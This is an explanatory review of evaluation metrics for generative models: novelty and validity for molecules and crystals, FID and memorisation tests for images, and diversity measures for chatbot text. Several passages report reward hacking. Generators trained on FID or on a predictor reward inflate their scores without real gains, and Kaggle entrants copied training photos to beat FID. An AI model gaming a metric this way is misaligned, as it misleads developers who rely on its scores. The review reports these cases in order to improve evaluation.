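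Only 94.0% of the reference molecules from GEOM-Drugs pass the PoseBusters checks, so PoseBusters rejects some molecules that the researchers treat as correct. A generator that scores above 94% is therefore not necessarily more realistic than the data. A plausible shape also doesn't mean that a chemist could make the molecule or would want to.

### Degrees of novelty

AddCarbon gets full marks for novelty because the standard test checks only whether an exact copy is in the training data. Cretu and colleagues measure how similar each generated molecule is to its nearest neighbour in the training data. They convert every molecule into a fingerprint, a list of 2,048 yes-or-no entries that record which small groups of atoms it contains. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. If two molecules share 40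 features and have 50 distinct features between them, their similarity is 0.8. The novelty score is 1 minus the average similarity to the nearest neighbour.

Zatom-2 scored 0.373, so its molecules had an average similarity of 0.627 to their closest training molecules. AddCarbon would probably score much lower, since one extra atom leaves most of a large molecule's features intact. The graded score still has no ideal value, because a generator could raise it by producing bizarre molecules, just as random tiles raise the variety of game levels.

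It also depends on how the fingerprint defines similarity. Pölsterl and Wachinger looked up the nearest training molecules to several test molecules, first by fingerprint and then by their own model's embeddings, and got quite different lists. One test molecule had no nitrogen, but all except one of its nearest neighbours by fingerprint contained it. The neighbours by embedding usually differed from the test molecule only in small parts, which seems closer to what most people mean by similar, though the researchers did not ask chemists to judge.

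### Novelty as a sanity check

The standard novelty score often fails to separate modern generators. In the GEOM-Drugs comparison by Franke and colleagues, every reported score was between 99.6% and 100%. Zhu and colleagues, who cite AddCarbon, describe novelty and uniqueness as "mainly sanity checks against memorization and duplication" and report them in an appendix. Memorisation is also a concern with image models, where exact matching is an even less adequate test for it.

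Their own results support this decision. The task was to generate polymers with a requested permeability to three gases, and the main measure was the average gap between the requested and predicted values. Graph GA, the search method that discards invalid molecules, scored 99.5% for novelty and 100% for uniqueness, while the researchers' model, CoMole, scored 93.9% and 84.8%. But Graph GA's average error was 2.08, compared with 0.43 for CoMole. Ranking the two by novelty and uniqueness would have favoured the one that was far worse at the task.

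The error is itself a proxy metric, because another neural network predicted the permeability and nobody made the polymers. CoMole was also trained with such predictions as a reward, which creates a risk of reward hacking. Zhu and colleagues therefore scored the same molecules with two other types of predictor, and CoMole still came first on average across all nine properties tested. This makes it less likely that CoMole exploited the quirks of one predictor, but all three predictors were trained on the same data and could share errors.

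Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?*, found that novelty can fall as validity rises. They asked several language models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, for molecules with particular properties. Across their experiments on general properties, such as absorption in the gut, validity correlated at −0.75 with novelty and −0.89 with uniqueness. When they asked for molecules that bind to a particular protein, almost none of the output succeeded, according to binding-prediction programs, but it was more varied than the output for the other tasks.

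Novelty is not always a by-product of failure. Tao and colleagues also counted the molecules that met the request, were new and were not repeats, much as Todd and colleagues did for Sokoban levels. On this combined measure, the small version of Llama 3 scored 0.556 and the large version 0.205. The large version followed instructions more reliably but produced more repeats. For a chemist who wants many different candidates, the small version was the better choice despite its lower validity.

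In this study, however, "new" means only that a molecule was absent from a collection of about 250,000 molecules and three smaller sets. The researchers used these sets because they could not search all of the language models' training data. A model could therefore copy a molecule from a chemistry article and still have it counted as new.

### Stable, unique and new crystals

Developers of generators for inorganic crystals, such as battery materials and semiconductors, face the same problems. A crystal is a small block of atoms, called the unit cell, repeated in every direction. The basic validity checks are lenient. Cretu and colleagues, for instance, accept a structure if the electric charges of its elements can balance, the cell is not vanishingly small and no two atoms are closer than 0.5 ångströms, which is shorter than any chemical bond.

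In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) used a stricter criterion for MatterGen, Microsoft's crystal generator, and counted the structures that were at once stable, unique and new. To test stability, they let the atoms settle into a low-energy arrangement in a quantum-mechanical calculation, then compared the crystal's energy with the lowest energy that known materials, alone or mixed, can reach with the same elements in the same proportions. The crystal counts as stable if it is no more than 0.1 electronvolts per atom above that level. For example, a crystal at −3.00 electronvolts per atom passes if the best known mixture is at −3.05, because the difference is 0.05.

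This stability test is a much better stand-in for a chemist's judgement than valence rules, because a crystal far above the limit would tend to break down into other materials. But a crystal that passes may still be impossible to make, and the test's result depends on which competing materials are already known.

A structure is unique if it matches no other generated structure, and new if it matches nothing in a large reference collection. Zeni and colleagues report that MatterGen's structures were more than twice as likely to be stable and new as those of earlier generators. They also show that uniqueness fell as the sample grew, from 100% for the first 1,000 structures to 52% after ten million.

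Metrics with similar names can again measure different things. Cretu and colleagues report that 4.92% of Zatom-2's crystals were "metastable, unique and novel", against 3.1% for the best of the other generators in their table. Three neural networks estimated the energies without the atoms first settling into lower-energy positions. The metric also excluded the most stable crystals, those with energies at or below that of the lowest-energy known mixture. So the 4.92% can't be compared with MatterGen's results.

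### How software matches crystals

Finding duplicates is harder for crystals than for game levels, because the same crystal has many correct descriptions. One researcher may list a unit cell of four atoms and another a cell of eight that contains the same pattern twice, or they may measure atom positions from different starting points. A widely used program, StructureMatcher, reduces both descriptions to the smallest repeating cell, scales them to the same volume and looks for the alignment that brings the atoms of one closest to those of the other.

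The program then needs limits on how much two matching crystals can differ. Cretu and colleagues allow differences of 30% in the cell's edge lengths and 10 degrees in its angles. They also allow atoms to be out of place by up to half the typical spacing between them. If each atom takes up 20 cubic ångströms, that spacing is the cube root of 20, or about 2.7 ångströms, so the limit is about 1.4 ångströms. Wider limits produce more matches and therefore lower novelty scores, so a developer could raise a generator's score by tightening them.

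Atomic disorder remains a problem whether the limits are wide or narrow. In an ordered crystal, each position belongs to a particular element, whereas in a disordered one, two elements share a set of positions more or less at random. A generator such as MatterGen has to put a definite element in every position, so it can describe only one possible arrangement of a disordered material.

Two generated structures might each have a repeating row of four positions shared equally by elements A and B, one in the order ABAB and the other AABB. An ordinary matcher would treat them as different crystals, and might match neither with a database entry that describes each position as half A and half B. A chemist who tried to make either one could end up with the same random mixture, in which case the check would have counted one known material as two new ones.

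### The dispute over TaCr2O6

Zeni and colleagues were aware of this problem and introduced a matcher that tests whether two structures could be ordered versions of the same disordered material. They used it in their counts of unique and new structures. They also chose one of MatterGen's suggestions, TaCr2O6, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, to be made in a laboratory. They had asked for a material with a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals, and the measured value was 169. They acknowledged that the tantalum and chromium atoms in the sample were disordered, unlike those in the predicted structure.

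The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt (2025) disputes the compound's novelty in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*. Juelsholt argues that the sample was Ta1/2Cr1/2O2, a disordered compound that researchers had reported in 1972 and that was in MatterGen's training data.

Disorder alone cannot explain why the check missed this. TaCr2O6 has two chromium atoms for each tantalum atom, whereas the 1972 compound has one, so a matcher that requires the same proportions of elements would treat them as different even if it handled disorder perfectly. The objection therefore depends on what the sample contained. If Juelsholt is right, the predicted formula may have been new even though the synthesised material was already known, and comparing predicted structures with a database could not have revealed that.

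The objection concerns novelty, not MatterGen's ability to aim for a property, since the sample's stiffness was still within 20% of the target. One compound is also too little evidence to tell how many of MatterGen's other "new" structures are already known. Specialists could estimate that by searching the literature for a random selection of them.

An earlier case suggests that the number could be large. In 2023, the team behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, reported that it had made 41 new compounds from computer predictions. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the results and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They estimated that two thirds were probably known disordered materials that the predictions had described as ordered.

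## Images: distance to real photographs and detection of memorised pictures

No formal rule can decide whether a generated picture is valid, the way a solver can for a game level or valence rules can for a molecule. Developers of image generators therefore usually compare a large set of generated pictures with a large set of real photographs, and treat the gap between the two as a sign of how realistic and varied the generated pictures would look to people. The usual measure of this gap is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) describes FID as the most popular metric of its kind, although researchers have repeatedly questioned how well it reflects visual quality.

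### How FID works

To calculate FID, a program first passes every picture through Inception-v3, a neural network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The network turns each picture into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. For each set of pictures, the program then calculates the mean of the embeddings and their covariance, which records how widely each number varies and how the numbers vary together. A mean and a covariance define a normal distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, and FID is the distance between the two normal distributions:

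FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here μ is a mean, Σ is a covariance matrix, and r and g stand for real and generated. The first term is the sum of the squared differences between the means. Tr is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. A lower FID is better.

If each picture had only one feature, the FID would be the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If that feature had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the real pictures, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in the generated pictures, the FID would be 1² + 0.5² = 1.25.

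Two different sets of pictures can have an FID of zero, because the formula compares only the means and covariances of their features. Suppose there is a single feature, which is −1 for half the real pictures, all of cats, and +1 for the other half, all of dogs. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. If the feature is normally distributed in the generated pictures with the same mean and variance, the FID is zero. Yet about 38% of the generated pictures lie between −0.5 and 0.5, where there are no real pictures, and these might look like a blend of cat and dog.

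In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) used a program to adjust 512 small images of random noise until the mean and covariance of their embeddings were close to those of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for 512 real photographs. Both figures are high partly because small samples inflate FID, which is why researchers normally use 50,000 pictures. The experiment shows that images can be deliberately optimised to score well on FID without looking realistic, but not that ordinary generators produce such images.

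### What people saw in 41 generators

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, ran a much larger test of whether FID matches human judgement. They paid 1,036 participants to make 207,000 judgements of pictures from 41 generators. Each generator was trained on one of four datasets: ImageNet, bedrooms, faces, or CIFAR10, a set of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles.

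Each participant judged pictures from one generator, mixed with real ones from its training data. After 40 practice pictures, the participant saw 200 more, one at a time, and decided whether each was real or fake. Participants knew that exactly half were real, had no time limit, and learned the correct answer after each choice. At least 25 people judged each generator. The generator's score was the human error rate, the share of the 200 pictures that people misjudged. An error rate of 50% would mean that people did no better than guessing.

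Many of the generators were diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step. Others were GANs, in which one network makes pictures while another learns to tell them from real ones. These are some of the results for ImageNet:

| Generator | Type | FID | Same distance with DINOv2 | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | Diffusion | 2.80 | 79.4 | 28.6% |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 214.9 | 15.3% |
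| GigaGAN | GAN | 4.16 | 228.4 | 21.2% |
| LDM | Diffusion | 4.29 | 112.4 | 30.9% |
| ADM | Diffusion | 11.84 | 203.5 | 26.6% |
| DiT, strong guidance | Diffusion | 17.24 | 99.2 | 33.0% |

StyleGAN-XL had the second-best FID of the 11 ImageNet generators, but people recognised its pictures as fake most easily. They mistook LDM's pictures for real ones twice as often, although LDM had a worse FID. Diffusion models had the highest human error rates on every dataset except faces, where the only diffusion model did about as well as the GANs.

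Stein and colleagues blame FID's errors on the Inception network. They mapped which parts of a picture most influenced FID. In portraits, these parts were often outside the face, and in bedrooms, they were concentrated on a single object. This is understandable, since the network was trained to name the main object in a photograph. It explains how FID can overlook faults that people notice, but does not fully explain why the errors favoured GANs.

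The researchers then kept the formula and tried eight other networks in place of the original. They recommend DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images without category labels. The table below gives Spearman correlations with the human error rates, calculated from the scores in their paper. Positive values indicate agreement.

| Dataset | Generators | FID | Same distance with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
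| CIFAR10 | 13 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet | 11 | −0.15 | 0.84 |
| Bedrooms | 8 | −0.17 | 0.98 |
| Faces | 9 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

Using DINOv2 greatly improved agreement with human judgement for ImageNet and bedrooms. It did not help for faces, although nine generators are too few for a reliable comparison. The paper's statement that the change "solves the discrepancy" is therefore too strong. Training without labels is not enough by itself to produce good agreement, because SwAV, which was also trained without labels, agreed poorly with people.

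Changing the formula mattered much less than changing the network. The kernel distance, a related measure that does not assume normal distributions, ranked the generators almost identically to FID. Stein and colleagues infer that FID's restriction to means and covariances does little harm in practice. The similar rankings only partly support this inference because, as Chen points out, the usual kernel distance has a similar limitation.

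### Why variety did not explain the gap

Comparison with human judgements might be an unfair test of FID, which is meant to reflect variety as well as realism. If diffusion models made realistic pictures that were all alike, a worse FID score would be correct, and participants who saw one picture at a time would not have noticed the lack of variety.

Stein and colleagues tested whether a lack of variety explained why FID ranked most diffusion models below GigaGAN. They computed the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different items a set contains, on 100 pictures from each ImageNet category. Most diffusion models came much closer than GigaGAN to the variety of the training data, yet GigaGAN had a better FID than every diffusion model except DiT. A lack of variety therefore cannot explain why FID ranked the others lower.

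Low variety partly explains why FID disagreed with human judges in one case. Guidance is a setting that makes a diffusion model keep more closely to the requested category, and the researchers included a version of DiT with strong guidance because it trades variety for realism. Its pictures fooled people most often, but each category contained the equivalent of 5.6 different pictures, compared with 14.2 for ordinary DiT and 15.9 for the training photographs. FID ranked this version last, while the distance based on DINOv2 ranked it second, so a developer who switches to DINOv2 should measure variety separately.

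The researchers also checked whether people mistook unusual photographs for fakes, which would penalise generators that produce varied images. They found no such tendency for ImageNet or faces. They found a weak tendency for the other two datasets, which came from a few defective training pictures, such as computer-drawn bedrooms.

### Copying and the dog-picture competition

None of these distances penalises copying. If a generator reproduces its training set exactly, the two sets of embeddings have the same mean and covariance, so the FID is zero. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 50,000 real ImageNet photographs from outside the training set have an FID of 1.68. FID therefore rates an exact copy of the training set as better than new photographs of the same kinds of object.

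*On Training Sample Memorization* (Bai, Raffel and Lin, 2021) describes a public competition on the website Kaggle that gave people a reason to exploit this. The 924 teams had 20,579 real dog photographs to learn from, and the best five teams won $2,000 each. They made 11,192 submissions in total, each containing 10,000 small pictures of dogs.

The organisers expected copying, so they added a penalty to FID. For each generated picture, a program finds the training photograph with the most similar embedding. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The memorisation distance, s, is the average of 1 minus this similarity. The adjusted score, MiFID, is:

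MiFID = FID / s if s is below a chosen threshold

MiFID = FID otherwise

If the threshold is 0.2, an entry with an FID of 10 and a memorisation distance of 0.1 gets a MiFID of 100. An entry with the same FID and a distance of 0.25 keeps its score of 10. (The real formula adds a tiny constant to s, to avoid dividing by zero for exact copies.)

Bai and colleagues also read the code behind the top 1,000 submissions. Some teams had submitted training photographs with slight alterations, such as cropping or added noise. Others had built networks that looked like ordinary GANs but had learned to reproduce one training photograph for each input. These entries had the best FIDs. The penalty caught most of them and made the manual review about five times faster, but it wrongly penalised some honest entries and missed some copies. The organisers chose the final threshold after entries closed, to separate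 copies from honest work as cleanly as possible. A developer using MiFID on a new dataset wouldn't have that advantage.

Among 500 honest entries, FID and the memorisation distance had a correlation above 0.95, so entries with better FIDs were closer to the training photographs. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign of widespread unintentional memorisation. This is weak evidence, because a generator that learns to draw better dogs will also move closer to photographs of dogs. They reply that the correlation remained high in the top 100, where they could barely see differences in quality. A stronger test would have measured whether generated images came closer to the training set than new real photographs did.

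The competition was also an early sign that the choice of network can affect rankings. The public ranking used Inception, and the final ranking used another network, NASNet, with some extra photographs. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93 across all the final submissions, but the top 500 honest entries moved by an average of 95 places, and the two top fives had only one entry in common.

### Tests for memorised pictures

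Other researchers have designed tests that are supposed to detect only memorisation. To check three of them, Stein and colleagues first looked for copies directly. They measured the pixel-by-pixel distance from each generated picture to its nearest training picture, then divided it by that training picture's average distance to its own neighbours. This adjusts for plain pictures, such as an aeroplane in a clear sky, which may be close to many others without being copies of any.

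The search found that most generators trained on CIFAR10 had copied some training images. It found no conclusive pixel-level copies from the three larger datasets, though a few pictures from the ImageNet and bedroom generators closely resembled training images. The best results with DINOv2 on those larger datasets were therefore not due to widespread copying.

The three tests did not reliably identify the generators that copied most. AuthPct counts a generated picture as authentic unless it is closer to its nearest training picture than that training picture is to its own nearest neighbour. The C_T score checks whether training pictures are closer to generated pictures than to real ones held back for testing. With DINOv2 embeddings, AuthPct and the third test, FLS-POG, showed no consistent relation to the share of copies. The C_T score did change with the share of copies in the expected direction,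 but apparently not because it detected copying. When the researchers replaced the training pictures with test pictures, which the generators had never seen, C_T and AuthPct hardly changed.

CIFAR10 has some near-duplicates in its training and test sets, which could account for part of that similarity. An experiment with artificial points avoids this problem. A C_T score well below zero is supposed to indicate copying. A generator that had memorised its training points scored −25.3, but one that copied nothing and produced only the centres of five clusters scored −16.1. AuthPct classed only 41% of a perfect generator's points as authentic. Both tests responded in another experiment, in which all the generated faces became increasingly close copies of training faces. The tests can therefore detect copying when nothing else is wrong, but other properties of a generator can produce similar results.

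Stein and colleagues recommend the direct search, although someone has to tune it by hand for each dataset and inspect the matches. Comparing pixels, like comparing tiles in game levels, may also miss a copy that is shifted slightly to one side. Their study was not designed to detect collages made from pieces of several training pictures.

### Separating fidelity from coverage

A single distance cannot show whether a generator's pictures are unrealistic or too similar to one another. Researchers therefore often report one score for how closely the generated pictures resemble real ones (fidelity) and another for how much of the real data they cover. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) explains the most common pair, precision and recall, and proposes replacements called density and coverage.

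All four measures use a ball around each embedding that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall inside the ball of at least one real picture. Recall is the share of real pictures that fall inside the ball of at least one generated picture. An outlier can distort both because its distant neighbours give it a very large ball.

Suppose four real pictures have embeddings of 0, 1, 2 and 10, four generated ones have embeddings of 5, 15, 16 and 17, and k is 2. The ball around the real outlier at 10 has a radius of 9 and contains all the generated pictures, so precision is 100%. The ball around the generated outlier at 5 has a radius of 11 and contains all the real pictures, so recall is also 100%. The generator gets perfect scores on both measures although none of its pictures is near a real one.

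Density is the average number of real pictures' balls that each generated picture falls into, divided by k. Here each generated picture falls into one, so density is 0.5. Coverage is the share of real pictures whose ball contains at least one generated picture, here one in four, or 25%. Naeem and colleagues proved that if the real and generated pictures come from the same distribution, density averages exactly 1. With large samples and the recommended k of 5, coverage then averages about 97%.

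In practice, these measures don't cleanly separate realism from variety. With DINOv2 and other good networks, Stein and colleagues found that recall and coverage, which are supposed to reflect variety, correlated fairly strongly with people's judgements of realism. They also found that high precision did not consistently go with high realism. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, real ImageNet photographs had a precision of 0.75, and every generator scored higher, up to 0.82.

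Precision and recall can still help to explain FID. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, generated pictures with an older diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and varied the number of noise-removal steps from 15 to 50. More steps generally improved the pictures, according to a model that predicts human preferences. FID also improved when they compared the pictures with photographs of faces, but it got worse when they used more mixed collections, such as ImageNet. FID followed precision more closely on the faces and recall more closely on the mixed collections, where recall could fall as quality rose. Using a better network, DINOv2, did not remove this dependence on the dataset. No people rated the pictures, and all of them came from one generator.

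### The case that every such metric is flawed

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that all current fidelity and diversity metrics are flawed. They tested six pairs of these metrics on simple artificial data for which the right answer is known, such as two normal distributions that gradually move apart. Out of 30 pass-or-fail criteria, density passed 18, coverage 13, precision 11 and recall 9. None of the other eight metrics passed more than 13.

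All 12 metrics detected when two distributions moved apart, but none detected a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical, because the matching dimensions dominate the overall distance. All 12 also changed with dataset size. Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current metric can establish whether a generator is good in absolute terms. For comparing generators, they advise choosing metrics suited to the faults of interest, then checking whether several of them agree.

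Räisä and colleagues anticipate the objection that artificial data are unrealistic, and reply that a metric that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complex ones. That is a reasonable warning, but a failure matters only if something similar happens among embeddings of photographs, which the paper does not test. The counts also make the metrics look worse than they are for some purposes. Thirteen of the 30 criteria require scores close to particular values, usually 0 or 1, in extreme cases, which matters for an absolute verdict but less for choosing between two generators. Räisä and colleagues accept that an imperfect metric can be useful. Their tests did not include FID.

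### Current practice and human preference

By 2026, the best generators had FIDs below the 1.68 of real photographs, though people could still tell generated pictures from real ones. Yang and colleagues used FID itself as a training reward and showed that such a low score can mean little. They also trained versions of the same generator to reduce the distance in other networks' embeddings. For an overall score, they divided a generator's distance from the training set by that of new real photographs and averaged this ratio over six networks, so real photographs score 1.

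| Pictures | FID | Six-network average |
|---|---|---|
| New real photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| Original generator | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Trained on Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| Trained on SigLIP | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| Trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 |

The version trained on Inception has by far the best FID relative to its six-network score. Yang and colleagues judged its pictures better than the original generator's, but found that versions trained on newer networks produced objects with better structure, even when training had made their FIDs worse.

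Yang and colleagues also asked people to choose between pairs of pictures. People preferred generators trained on the three-network combination to the original generators, and preferred real photographs to the best generator. The preference for real photographs contradicts FID, which rates the best generator above real photographs, but fits the six-network average, which does not. Both metrics fit the preference for the trained generators, so the study provides little evidence on which metric ranks generators better. The researchers say that the average does not replace human evaluation.

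Replacing Inception with a single better network would not prevent this kind of reward hacking. In *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to match real photographs in DINOv2's embeddings alone. Its score improved from 1.81 to 1.01, where real photographs score 1.00. A generated lizard became hard to tell from a photograph, but a typewriter still had implausibly arranged keys. The researchers now use an average over 14 networks. To support it, they report that PickScore, itself a proxy for human judgement trained on human choices, rated their final generator above its best rival in 71.2% of comparisons.

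Metrics that average over several networks have spread quickly. *FeaTok* (October 2026) uses the six-network average as its main score and reports FID only by convention. *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (November 2026) reports FID, two such averages, precision and recall. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) describes the average distance between pairs of pictures as a common measure of variety, with distance measured using networks that imitate human judgements of similarity.

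*Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) calls human preference arenas the gold standard for overall comparisons between generators. On these websites, visitors choose between pictures without knowing which model made them. Developers also use LLM judges that can read images, and tests of particular skills such as counting objects or writing legible text.

How well automatic scores match human judgements depends heavily on the task. In *WaiT for the Signal* (2026), a variant of FID correlated at 0.70 with human ratings across 116 groups of pictures, each with a different kind of distortion, such as blur or noise. Detecting such distortions is a different task from ranking good generators. *MIBE* (2026) tested 12 metrics on pictures that combine several specified people or objects, and found that all four families of metric agreed only weakly with human preferences. Even models trained to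 predict such preferences did poorly. A face-recognition score did much better on the narrower question of whether a picture preserved a person's identity, agreeing with human choices 87.2% of the time where the reference pictures showed people.

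## Short texts: measuring how varied a set of answers is

Judging answers one at a time, or rating a single story's creativity, cannot show how much a chatbot repeats itself. Developers therefore collect many answers to the same question and compute how much they differ.

### Four measures of variety

Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number of n-grams. If a set has 20 two-word sequences and 8 of them are different, its Distinct-2 is 0.4. Self-BLEU is the average of each text's BLEU overlap with the others. Researchers often subtract it from 1 so that a higher value means more variety.

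The mean embedding distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair of texts.

The mean distance between pairs of answers becomes less informative as variety increases. Suppose a large set of answers falls into equal groups, with identical answers inside each group (distance 0) and nothing in common between groups (distance 1). The mean distance is about 0.5 with two groups, 0.75 with four and 0.88 with eight, so each doubling of the number of different answers raises it by less.

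Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that would give 2, 4 and 8 for these sets. A program fills an n × n table with the similarity of every pair of items, with 1 for each item paired with itself, and divides the table by n. It then finds the table's eigenvalues, which show how many independent directions the set spreads over and how much of it lies along each. The eigenvalues, λ, add up to 1, and the score is:

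Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

For two answers with a similarity of 0.5, the divided table has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.25 in the other two places. Its eigenvalues are 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The sum in the formula is 0.562, so the two answers count as about e^0.562 ≈ 1.75 different items. Two identical answers would count as 1, and two answers with nothing in common would count as 2.

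The developer chooses how to measure similarity, and any faults in that measure affect the Vendi score. Friedman and Dieng advise using the score with a measure of quality. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds versions with different sensitivities. It recommends measuring variety with a version that responds more to rare items, and detecting repetition with another that responds most to duplicates.

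### Different words and different ideas

Suppose two chatbots each give four answers to the question "What should I do on Saturday?"

| Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|
| Head out and watch a film. | You could go to the cinema. |
| See something on the big screen. | You could go to the beach. |
| Catch whatever the cinema is showing. | You could go to the gym. |
| Treat yourself to a new movie. | You could go to the museum. |

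Every answer has six words, so it has five two-word runs. Chatbot A never repeats a run, so its Distinct-2 is 20/20, or 1. Chatbot B uses the same four runs in every answer and changes only the last, so it has 8 different runs out of 20 and a Distinct-2 of 0.4. A simplified Self-BLEU that counts only two-word runs is 0 for A and 0.8 for B. A scores as far more varied on both measures, although it only rewords one suggestion while B makes four different ones.

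Random words get an excellent Self-BLEU score because they rarely repeat a sequence. If a program picks each word at random from a vocabulary of 10,000, the chance that two particular two-word sequences match is 1 in 100 million.

Self-BLEU can also miss differences because it compares each text with all the others at once. Wang and Chan (2019), in *Describing like Humans*, give the example of three picture captions: "zebras grazing grass", "grazing grass" and "zebras grazing". Every word and two-word sequence in each caption also appears in another, so the set can get the same score as three copies of "zebras grazing".

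### Early comparisons with human ratings

*Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) tested Distinct-n and Self-BLEU on everyday conversations. Several dialogue systems, all now obsolete, each produced a set of replies to the same point in a conversation. Three crowdworkers marked the replies they found appropriate, then rated how much the set varied in meaning.

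The Spearman correlation with these ratings was −0.13 for Distinct-2 and −0.15 for Self-BLEU-2, which uses runs of up to two words. The researchers had subtracted Self-BLEU from 1, so higher scores on both metrics mean more varied wording. Both correlations are therefore in the wrong direction, with more varied sets tending to get slightly lower ratings for variety.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the measures depend on wording, while people were rating meaning. That would explain correlations near zero, but not negative ones. They also suggest that the measures give high scores to varied replies even if the replies don't fit the conversation, which may explain the negative correlations. A system that produces odd replies will tend to use a wide range of words, and raters who had just marked those replies as inappropriate may have given the set little credit for variety.

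Comparing the systems' replies with several human-written ones worked better. For each human reply, a program finds the system's most similar reply, then averages these similarities. A system scores well only if its replies cover the different things that people said. The best versions of this measure correlated with the ratings at about 0.21, which is in the right direction but accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the rankings. Some of the agreement may also reflect how appropriate the replies were, since replies that resemble sensible human ones score higher. The measure also takes a lot of work, because people had to write four new replies for each of 6,740 points in the test conversations.

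Self-BLEU did much better in Wang and Chan's study, where crowdworkers rated nine sets of captions for each of 100 pictures. A combined version, again subtracted from 1, had a Spearman correlation of 0.58 with their ratings. Wang and Chan's own measure, an eigenvalue-based forerunner of the Vendi score, reached 0.62. These raters were told to count differences in words and sentence structure as well as meaning, so they were rating much the same thing that Self-BLEU measures. The two studies also used different kinds of text, so the instructions may not fully explain the difference in results.

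### Separating wording from content

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant tested the two kinds of variety separately. In their first test, language models that are also long out of date wrote sets of ten story endings, replies or sentence completions at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. Tevet and Berant then checked how closely each measure's scores tracked the temperature.

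For the second test, crowdworkers wrote five responses that differed as much as possible in content. The same workers then picked one of their responses and rephrased it five times without changing its meaning. A good measure of content variety should score the set of different responses higher than the set of rephrasings. The table shows the range of Spearman correlations across the three types of text.

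| Measure | Temperature test | Content test |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76 to 0.91 | 0.33 to 0.57 |
| Sentence-BERT embeddings | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.59 to 0.77 |
| Human ratings | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.63 to 0.85 |

Because there are only two kinds of set, a measure that separated them perfectly, with no tied scores, would reach a correlation of only about 0.87 in the last column. For story endings, the human ratings therefore separated the sets almost perfectly, at 0.85, and the embeddings came close, at 0.77.

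Distinct-n correlated more strongly with temperature than human ratings did, but was much worse at detecting variety in content. Tevet and Berant infer that raising the temperature mostly changes the wording. A developer who raised the temperature and saw Distinct-n improve could easily mistake more varied wording for more varied ideas.

Distinct-n still did better than chance on content, since different ideas usually need different words. To remove this advantage, Tevet and Berant selected 3,000 sets in which Distinct-n had no relation to content. All the neural measures did worse on these sets than on the full collection, so embeddings also partly reflect differences in wording. For replies, the best neural measure reached 0.6, compared with 0.7 for human ratings.

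The study also compared two ways of collecting human ratings of variety. In the temperature test on replies, asking people to rate a whole set worked better than averaging their ratings of each pair (0.81 against 0.74) and cost about a third as much.

### Counting answers that add something new

A program can also sort the answers into groups and count the groups, instead of averaging similarities. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. For example, two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same.

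They labelled 1,100 pairs of model answers by this rule and trained a neural network on 1,000 of them. On the remaining 100 pairs, the network matched the human labels 79% of the time according to the main text, but 71% according to an appendix. It did better than BLEU and other standard similarity measures. But one researcher was responsible for the labelling, according to the paper's list of contributions, so the network may have learned one person's idea of what counts as new.

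A program counts the distinct answers by comparing each new answer with a randomly chosen member of every existing group. It adds the answer to the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. Zhang and colleagues did this for ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts, from 20 models that are now old.

They also calculated a utility score, which combines variety with quality. They assumed that after each answer a user has a 0.8 probability of asking for another, so later answers count for less. Repeated answers count for nothing. If every answer is rated 8 out of 10, a model that gives the same answer ten times scores about 1.8, while a model that gives ten different answers scores 8.

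| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, gave the most varied answers, but many were poor, so its utility was lower than GPT-4o's. The quality scores came from another proxy, a model trained to predict human preferences.

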